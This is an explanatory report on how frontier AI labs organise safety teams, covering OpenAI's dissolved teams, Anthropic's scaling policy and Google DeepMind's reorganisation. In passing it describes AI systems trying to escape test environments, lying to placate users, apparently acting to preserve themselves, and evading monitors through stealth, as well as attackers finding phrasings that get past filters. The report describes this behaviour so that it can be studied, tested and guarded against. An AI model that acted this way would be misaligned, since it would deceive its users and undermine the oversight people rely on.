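# Will frontier AI labs keep dedicated safety teams? The evidence and the forecasts

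## What is a dedicated safety team?

A dedicated safety team is a standing group inside an AI company, with its own lead and staff, whose main job is to reduce the harm the company's models might do. Some frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have one, while others dissolved theirs or never formed one. Enough of these teams have disappeared since 2023 that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, now estimate the probability of a leading lab having none, where "leading" depends on the size of a lab's recent training runs. An organisation chart is not enough to tell whether a lab has such a team, because a lab can test its models for dangerous abilities, publish a policy on what it will do about the results, and still have no group whose main job is safety.

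The policy is the easiest part to see from outside. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in 2023, a document that sets out which capabilities trigger which protections and who decides. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. These documents vary in how clearly they identify who does the work. One framework graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes separate risk teams with the authority to intervene in product launches, but scores 0% on both audit and oversight by the board or a similar body. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, mentions a "safety organization leader" in passing. It says test results are "compiled into a Capabilities Report" but does not name the group that compiles them.

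### Four kinds of work

Inside a lab, "safety" covers at least four kinds of work, and they have little in common from day to day.

Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might run a model as an agent in a sealed test environment, check whether it tries to get out or lies to placate the user, and then change the training until the model stops. OpenAI lists both behaviors as evidence of a failure.

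Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model, Astra, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude in August 2026 that it could not rule out the model having the highest level of cyber capability in its framework.

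Safeguards are the filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit misuse of a released model. When someone finds a phrasing that gets past the filters, safeguards staff block it, then look for and ban other accounts that used it. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit assigns this work to "platform safety" teams, which also pass what they learn back to the safety teams upstream.

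Preparation for social and policy effects addresses harms that no filter on a single product can stop. A typical task is helping legislators draft rules for labeling AI-generated images and videos, and OpenAI reports supporting such bills in Florida and California. The scope of this work changes. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, partly because it considered that many persuasion risks need a society-wide response.

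A lab can staff one kind of safety work and neglect the others. A company with two hundred people reviewing abusive accounts and no alignment researchers has many safety staff or none, depending on whether the count includes account reviewers.

Information security is easy to mistake for safety work, but hiring security engineers does not give a lab a safety team. Security staff protect a lab's systems, especially the model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), from thieves and rogue insiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives security its own chapter and lists a Chief Information Security Officer alongside a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed environment with few permissions, as a protection against insiders,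 while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists it as a protection against the model.

A safety team can be hard to distinguish from public relations, since it is good publicity whether or not it achieves anything. When OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, leopold, an employee posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to apply. One reader asked whether senior management would listen if the team concluded that OpenAI should stop its research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work). If not, the reader wrote, the team might be "safety-washing". Another replied that paying people to study the effects of the technology was good in itself. The first reader's question is fair to ask a company, but it is too strict as a definition of a safety team, because a team that could never shut the company down may still find faults that engineers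 then fix. A more workable test is whether the team's findings ever change a model or a release, or only the company's press statements, in which case the charge of safety-washing is right.

### A team, a function and a committee

A function is a job that an organisation has to get done, whoever does it. For example, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as independent checking of a company's governance and risk controls, with a direct line to the board. One staffing option it includes is outsourcing all of the work, so a company could have the function without employing anyone in it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a function rather than a team. Signatories must allocate responsibility for checking their own risk management, but Gomez and colleagues note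 that they keep discretion over how to structure the checking. In its chapter on allocating responsibility, OpenAI names two legal entities rather than teams, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code.

A committee consists of people with other jobs who meet to advise or decide. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members review reports on each major release. The company's leadership appoints them from across the company for one-year terms. When OpenAI created the group in 2023, it called it a "cross-functional advisory body" and distinguished it from the Preparedness team. By 2025 OpenAI was calling it "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". Company announcements often use the word "team" for committees like this.

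A single officer is not a team either. Anthropic promised in its first framework to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. The post gives outsiders a named person to hold responsible, but both men held it alongside another senior job.

A lab can also have a safety team and still leave the safety function undone. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams at AI companies rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management. Excellent alignment researchers may publish all year without any of them feeling responsible for next month's release.

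Expert opinion gives limited guidance on what counts as a dedicated safety team. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 specialists from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities averaged 1.7. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each averaged 1.4, and an internal audit team 1.3. The respondents agreed with nearly everything (the average over all 50 statements was 1.39), which Schuett and colleagues attribute partly to abstract wording. The best-supported of these four statements is also about headcount, so a lab could satisfy it even if each of those employees worked in a different department.

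### Three arrangements

In practice, the important questions are who writes the risk assessment before a release, who reads it, and who can delay the release because of it. The reader can be someone outside the company. Anthropic writes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say over who sits on the company's board, the power to request external review of those reports. But the answers depend mostly on where a company places its safety staff within the organization.

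When a company has one central safety team, that team runs or oversees the tests, writes the assessment and sends it to the chief executive, a committee or the board. The Preparedness team that leopold advertised was meant to work this way, as the main group for evaluations, forecasting and assessment of catastrophic risk, and it was also meant to maintain the framework itself. A central team does not necessarily make the final decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Under rules like these, the head of a central team who wants to delay a release has to persuade the person who decides, and the position makes that person easier to reach.

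Embedded safety staff work inside research or product groups and report to the managers of those groups. In a coding group, for example, they assess the coding product and give their findings first to the manager who promised its launch date. That manager and the executive above can delay the release, but the safety staff can only ask them to. Schuett would also place the first responsibility on such managers, meaning research leads at smaller labs, product managers at large technology companies, and at the top the executive in charge of research or product development. But he is adapting a model from finance and other industries in which a separate risk function supports and challenges those managers, and internal audit checks both. A lab that only embeds its safety staff has adopted the part of that model in which managers check their own products.

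The mixed arrangement is closer to what Schuett has in mind. A small central group writes rules on which tests to run, which score counts as a warning and what a report must contain. Staff in the product groups run the tests and draft the assessments. The central group reads the drafts, sends back the weak ones and combines the rest into one document for the chief executive or the board. If the rules require the central group's approval, a launch waits until the group approves it or the chief executive overrules the group. Otherwise, the group must again rely on persuasion, and it is now further from the people it has to persuade.

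Schuett reports two old complaints about divided systems of this kind. The central staff may not notice that they see only what the product groups choose to show them, and, in a line he takes from Davies and Zhivitskaya, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". It is hard to say how much weight these complaints deserve. Three quarters of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey reported that their organisations followed the model, but in 2022 Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Any claim about which of the three arrangements is safest therefore rests on judgement.

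### Forty people change desks

Imagine a lab with 1,000 employees, 40 of whom form a safety team under a head of safety who reports to the chief executive. Before each release, the team runs 60 tests and writes one risk assessment. The lab then abolishes the head of safety's post and moves eight of the team's members into each of its five product groups, perhaps because people who sit beside the engineers hear about problems sooner. It still employs all 40 people and runs all 60 tests.

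| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| People whose main job is safety | 40 (4% of staff) | 40 (4% of staff) |
| Tests before each release | 60 | 60 |
| Who sets their priorities | The head of safety | Five product managers |
| Risk assessments | One, for the whole model | Five, one for each product |
| Who answers for the whole picture | The head of safety | Nobody below the chief executive |

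An outsider who counts people or tests will find no change. But suppose the eight people in the coding group find that the model can write a working attack on a known software flaw, and the eight in the chat group find that it is good at persuading people to reveal their passwords. Each result might be tolerable alone, but together they amount to a good part of a cyberattack, and the person whose job was to consider them together no longer has that job. According to Schuett, such gaps open when two teams each assume that the other has taken care of the risk.

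Delay also works differently, because all five products run on the same underlying model. If the manager of the chat group agrees to wait, only the chat product is delayed, and the same model is released that week in the other four.

Two people could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about whether this lab has a safety team. One might say yes, because forty people still work full-time on reducing harm from the models and the tests still run. The other might say no, because the forty now report to product managers and nobody is responsible for the safety work as a whole. Both would agree that the lab still has safety staff, but they disagree about whether "team" means the people or the structure that held them together. The answer could also depend on reporting lines that the table doesn't show. If each group of eight has its own safety lead, the lab arguably has five small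 safety teams instead of one. If each of the forty reports individually to a product manager, it has none. A press release about "building safety into every product" would be accurate in both cases.

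## How do Anthropic and Google DeepMind organise safety work?

In early September 2026, Google moved about 90 people who assess the risks and social effects of AI out of Google DeepMind, the research lab that builds its Gemini models, and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google DeepMind kept another group whose main job is safety, and Anthropic has several. Both companies present safety as part of their purpose, so their safety teams ought to be fairly secure.

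Anthropic has published detailed rules on who makes decisions, but they cover little about its teams. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have described their team in detail but have written much less about who can stop a release.

### Anthropic's teams and its one named officer

Anthropic divides its safety work among several groups, including alignment, safeguards, interpretability and a frontier red team. The interpretability group examines the computations inside a model to find out what produces its behavior, and the frontier red team tests what an attacker could do with a new model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* assigns the assessment of a model to Anthropic's "internal subject matter experts" and gives none of these groups a named role in its risk procedure. Anthropic could therefore still follow that procedure if it dissolved all four groups and moved their members to product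 teams.

Anthropic makes firmer commitments about what safety work it will do than about how it will organise the people who do it. It publishes a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is for its own testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to find such holes) combined. Another is to log all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by staff or models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two earlier goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on how different data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. These goals keep specialists in demand, and outsiders can notice when the company misses one, but Anthropic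 says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

The policy guarantees only one safety post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, which Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models based on the risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer also oversees whether the work gets "sufficient resources". This is the closest Anthropic comes in the policy to promising a level of staffing, but it sets no minimum number of people.

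Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* cites his warning that AI is developing faster than humans can control it. That warning is serious coming from someone in his position, but a lead's departure is weak evidence about a team's future. It matters more whether his successor gets the same staff and access to executives.

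In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This probably makes the company's systems safer to rely on, and it shows that management will take people off products for such work. But it doesn't make the alignment or red-team groups any larger, and management could also move the engineers back.

### When Anthropic would pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, ended that promise. The policy now lists the measures Anthropic expects to take on its own separately from more demanding ones, which it recommends to the whole industry but will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest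 protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

This argument has some merit, since a pause at one company doesn't affect another's models. But any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will be the first to pause.

The remaining promises are conditional, and the two that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic narrowed the second condition in July 2026. The company would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other factors kept the overall pace flat.

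If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay development or release.

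If Anthropic were a month ahead of two rivals, one of them careless, neither promise to delay would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be careful. Anthropic gives a very similar situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it also undertakes to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises do not cover. But a safety team that wanted a delay in this situation could not point to a promise that requires management to pause.

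### Who approves a Claude model

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, the company's published assessment of its models' dangers, and decide on any development or release plans that follow from it. They then send their decision to the board and the outside Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to a danger other companies' models already pose, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. The board and the Trust must then approve the report as well. Version 3 therefore gives the Trust, an outside body, a veto when the company's reasoning depends on its competitors, which is also when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. GovAI points out that the reports also let Anthropic declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high while deciding to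 proceed itself.

It is uncertain how much the Trust would use its powers. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 forum post, quotes the company's original description of the Trust as five trustees, insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic, who would elect a majority of the board within four years. One commenter on the post believed that directors of a public benefit corporation could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. Besides the power to ask for an external review, the Trust gained formal rights in April 2026 to receive regular briefings and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. But it still has to influence ordinary releases through the directors it elects.

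Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. The previous version of the policy, which still applied, set a threshold at models that can fully automate entry-level AI research. For any model over it, the company had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned goals and explaining what it had done about them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was under the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling out that capability was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, and published a version of it on 10 February.

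Under the July 2026 rules, a similar result would take this route in the next Risk Report:

1. The experts assess the risk and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report along with the criticism, and decide.
4. The board and the Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism.

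Management can overrule the safety staff at the third step. If the experts conclude that a model might tamper with its successor's training, but the two executives find the risk acceptable, the model goes ahead and the board learns of the disagreement afterwards (unless the marginal-risk exception applies). The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two executives.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the four steps are written for the reports. The main check before such a model reaches users is the officer's duty to approve releases.

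Staff who object have some protection. At least 200 employees see the complete report, although until July 2026 everyone with regular clearance did. Employees can report policy violations anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to at least one board member. This helps someone who thinks the company has broken its policy, but does little for someone who thinks the chief executive followed the policy and weighed the risk badly. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, since it covers procedure and not outcomes.

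### Google DeepMind's safety team

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) as the main group at Google DeepMind working on technical ways to prevent existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah leads it. The lab's co-founder Shane Legg is more senior, and Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) names him as the leader of its technical AGI safety teams. A 2025 hiring notice, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, listed Shah, Anca Dragan, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as leaders and Legg as their executive sponsor.

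One group in ASAT builds systems that monitor AI agents, including by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. An interpretability group under Neel Nanda investigates suspicious behavior, and in one case found that a model's apparent attempt to preserve itself came from ambiguous instructions. Others study how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Still others set up "honeypots", realistic situations in which a model has an opportunity for sabotage and no innocent reason to take it.

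The team now works more directly on Gemini. It used to avoid the model's everyday problems because they seemed poor guides to the risks of later systems. Shah and Farquhar now think current models may be similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for the lessons to carry over. A newer group, Deep Alignment, works with Gemini's developers to get its methods into production. The interpretability group has helped build probes into Gemini. These are small detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. This should make the team harder to do without, because somebody has to maintain the probes, although embedded safety staff can also maintain a method once it is part of the product.

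Work on dangerous capabilities has already spread beyond ASAT. When Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, ASAT did much of the work under it. By July 2026 that work involved "a huge number of teams across Google", Shah and Farquhar write. They present this as growth, and it may well be, since the framework has expanded to cover misalignment and harmful manipulation. But Google now combines a dedicated team with safety work spread across the company, so a reorganisation elsewhere in the company can affect the tests for dangerous capabilities.

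### The responsibility team moves out

In its September 2026 reorganisation, Google moved 90 people to its global affairs division. They had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Some feared that after the move they would no longer see what Gemini's developers were doing or know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused.

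Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its products. The change could bring those teams closer to one another, but it does not address the complaint, which was about their distance from the developers. Google itself thought this distance important in April 2024, when its *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible-AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

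Unlike the forty in the example, the 90 still form a team, but they have new superiors, who also present Google's case to governments. If a biological test on the next Gemini produces an awkward result, it will first be reported within a division that has a strong interest in how that result looks.

### Who can hold a Gemini model

Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro combined work from several teams. ASAT tested whether the model could act stealthily and whether it understood its own situation, two abilities it would need to evade monitoring. The team also examined whether people could still follow the model's chain of thought. Partner teams had developed the methods for testing manipulation and cyberattacks. The results went into one report under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Shah and Farquhar cite as an example of work that "drives internal governance".

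ASAT drives governance but has no veto. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, when a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, the plan for dealing with it needed approval from corporate bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or a compliance council in Google's Trust and Safety organisation. These are committees in the sense of the previous section. If a council considers the planned protections adequate, it can set aside the testers' findings and let the model go ahead over ASAT's objection.

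The executives above the councils changed in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had run the lab since its founding, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Google abolished the separate post of chief executive of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's Chief AI Architect, now runs the lab. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, according to Observer. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue to advise the lab's leaders and work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", though as an adviser he cannot order a delay.

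### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what the public can't see at Anthropic concerns internal disagreements. The public can read a Risk Report but not the internal criticism that went to the chief executive with it. Anthropic says when it has redacted something and tries to explain why, though only in general terms where the material is sensitive. External reviews requested by the Trust can be private, so the public might never learn the findings.

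It can be hard to establish even basic facts about a decision at Google. Outsiders can identify the sub-teams, and Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists them, including a mitigations group that bans accounts and trains models to refuse requests. But Shah and Farquhar note that most of their team's work on mitigations is unpublished, and they do not report any case in which ASAT asked for a delay. The move of the 90 became public because the *Journal* saw an internal email and message-board discussions.

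Such leaks depend on people being willing to talk. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (Spider's Web, 2026) recounts a November 2026 *Washington Post* report on contracts that bar some of Google DeepMind's British staff from criticising the company. One contract the newspaper saw extended the ban indefinitely after employment ended. Google said that it does not enforce such terms against former employees and has dropped them from new contracts. Current staff want the old contracts changed too, which is reasonable, because a company can go back on an assurance more easily than on a signed amendment. Anthropic has promised in its policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that discourages current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Silence from former Google DeepMind staff is therefore weaker evidence that all is well than silence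 from former Anthropic staff.

### How far a company's purpose protects a team

Farquhar and Shah (2026), recruiting for ASAT in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, told applicants that the team had "significant leadership support" and that its control measures would soon be essential to safety. Shah has also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that company safety teams probably do more than anyone else to determine what technical work is done to make AI systems safe. He has an interest in believing this, but the probes and monitors his team has put into production are evidence for it.

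Within about six weeks of the hiring post, the lab had a new head and the responsibility team was on its way out. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) linked the upheaval to delayed models and exhausted staff, problems that a safety team can't solve for management. ASAT stayed where it was. The support its leaders described may have been genuine, but it came from particular executives, whom Google could replace without consulting anyone outside the company.

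Anthropic has put more of its support for safety work in writing, but it can change those written commitments fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside checks, while another reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Report.

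People who had founded their company for the sake of safety made the largest change, which was to end the unconditional promise to hold back unsafe models. They justified it partly by the need to continue safety research. Leaders who think this way have good reason to keep a safety team, since its work is part of their case for continuing to compete. They have less reason to let it stop a release, because by their own argument they could lose the position that makes the research possible if they paused. A dedicated safety team at such a company may therefore last for many years and still be overruled on the most important decisions.

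## What has happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

Between May 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that journalists have described as safety teams, and in August 2026 it denied having dissolved a fourth. It employed other safety staff throughout. In the summer of 2026 it still had a head of safety, people testing its models for dangerous abilities, and a vice president who had come from alignment research. The argument is therefore about how the company organises these people and whom they report to.

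OpenAI split its safety work among three teams in 2023, after Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, stepped down that July. The company gave up looking for a replacement and put the three teams in place of his division, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Superalignment on aligning systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the underlying models. Safety Systems has had the least attention and the least eventful history of the three, and it still had its name and a head in July 2026.

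| Team | Started | Ended | Main job | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | Research on aligning AI more capable than people | Other research groups; both leaders left OpenAI |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | End of July 2026 according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | Testing for catastrophic risks | Separate leads for each subject |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
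| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Seven people to other teams |

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and the researcher Jan Leike. Developers usually teach a model to behave well by having people rate its answers, but this fails once the answers are too complicated for people to rate. The team had four years to find a method that would still work.

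OpenAI also promised the team computing power, which alignment researchers need because they test their ideas by training models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* puts the pledge at 20% of the company's computing power. But OpenAI promised only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, while the company kept buying more. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, it could keep its promise by giving the team 2% of the new total.

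OpenAI apparently didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Fortune (2024) listed the news of this failure among several embarrassments that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had faced by May 2024. A team without the computing power it needs keeps its name, staff and place on the organisation chart, but can't run many of its experiments. Anyone who only checked whether the team existed would have missed the problem until May.

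Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company described the change as integrating the group more deeply into its research. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* reports Leike's less flattering explanation. If he was right, OpenAI was already neglecting safety before the two left, and dissolving the team only formalized that.

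The members who moved to other research groups became embedded safety staff and may have continued some of their work there. But OpenAI lost the work of the team's leaders. Leike joined Anthropic to head a new team, according to Improve the News' *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to develop only safe AI systems and raised $1 billion in September.

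### AGI Readiness and the other departures of 2024

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence. The team worked on policy and did not train or test models. Brundage resigned in October 2024, saying he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the remaining members joined various other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*.

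Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended when their leaders left. OpenAI could have appointed new leaders, as it did at Safety Systems that year, when Lilian Weng left and Johannes Heidecke took over. The company needed Safety Systems' work for every release, while Superalignment was preparing for systems that did not yet exist and management could do without AGI Readiness's advice. That may be why OpenAI replaced only the Safety Systems leader, though it has never said so.

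Many other senior people left in 2024, and not all of them had worked on safety. John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August. In September, Mira Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice president of research) announced that they were leaving. Zoph later came back.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that roughly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August. He told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on AGI risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He dated his loss of confidence to November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI quickly rehired him, and three directors concerned with AGI safety lost their seats. He acknowledged that he had no access to what happened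 behind the scenes. His evidence about research publication is stronger, because he could observe the process in his own job.

### Mission Alignment was about the mission

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In early 2026, OpenAI moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The company called this a routine reorganisation.

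"Alignment" in the team's name meant keeping the company and its staff in line with the mission, but several journalists took it to mean alignment research. Ropek (2026), in the TechCrunch article *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, first described the team as working on making AI systems safe and aligned with human values. TechCrunch later changed that opening, and the version Ftrain quotes describes a team "designed to communicate the company's mission to the public and to its own employees". By then the first description had spread. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, called the team a "core safety-focused unit". Five months later, The Next Web still called the team Superalignment's successor, and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be.

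Platformer's description of Mission Alignment and TechCrunch's revised one agree, and OpenAI's later organisation is consistent with them. In July 2026, months after the team had ended, Mia Glaese was OpenAI's head of alignment and was running alignment research. So the end of Achiam's team did not end alignment research at OpenAI, and probably took little away from it. A group that keeps reminding staff of the company's mission might affect what they are willing to build, and Achiam described his next job as "seeing around corners to figure out what can go wrong", but reducing the harm from OpenAI's models was not the team's main job.

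The confusion affects the tallies people quote. Panda counted two safety units that OpenAI had disbanded, Superalignment and then Mission Alignment, and left out AGI Readiness. Six months later The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness, but not Mission Alignment. A strict count would include Superalignment and exclude Mission Alignment. It would include AGI Readiness only if policy advice counts as safety work, and Preparedness only if the *Financial Times* is right.

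### Three heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to find out whether its models could help cause a catastrophe and, if so, how to contain the danger. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was its first head. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over.

Candela gave up the post in the spring of 2025. A company spokesperson said then that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led the Safety Advisory Group for two months, effectively ran all the governance work, including decisions about which protections a model needed. Responsibility for catastrophic risk at OpenAI now lay with that committee rather than with the head of a team.

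In February 2026, Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro as the next head of Preparedness. OpenAI had hired him from Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI partly because they thought it took too little care. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said they would make changes across the company together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had just given one of its coding models a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity. Recruiting a specialist from a rival at that point suggests that OpenAI had not already decided to wind the team down. Within about five months, though, Scandinaro had a different job.

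### Safety moves under research

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was putting its safety teams under the same executive as research. Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems, reporting to Glaese.

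Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the reasons in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

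The safety teams continued to exist under a new superior. Google's reorganisation two months later did the opposite, moving staff away from the developers of Gemini. OpenAI's safety staff should now find it easier to learn what the researchers are doing. But Glaese, their new superior, is responsible for both safety and research, so she has to weigh one against the other if a safety test threatens to delay a training run. Her background in alignment is some reassurance, though OpenAI could give the post to someone else.

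Heidecke was one of four safety or ethics leaders who left that summer. Agarwal and Achiam left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Several commercial leaders left at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, who left for health reasons. Because so many executives left at once, the four safety and ethics departures are weak evidence that management was pushing out safety people in particular. But they left the company with few senior people who had seen its safety procedures develop. Axios also relayed a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

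### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The *Financial Times* reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining the company before going public, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

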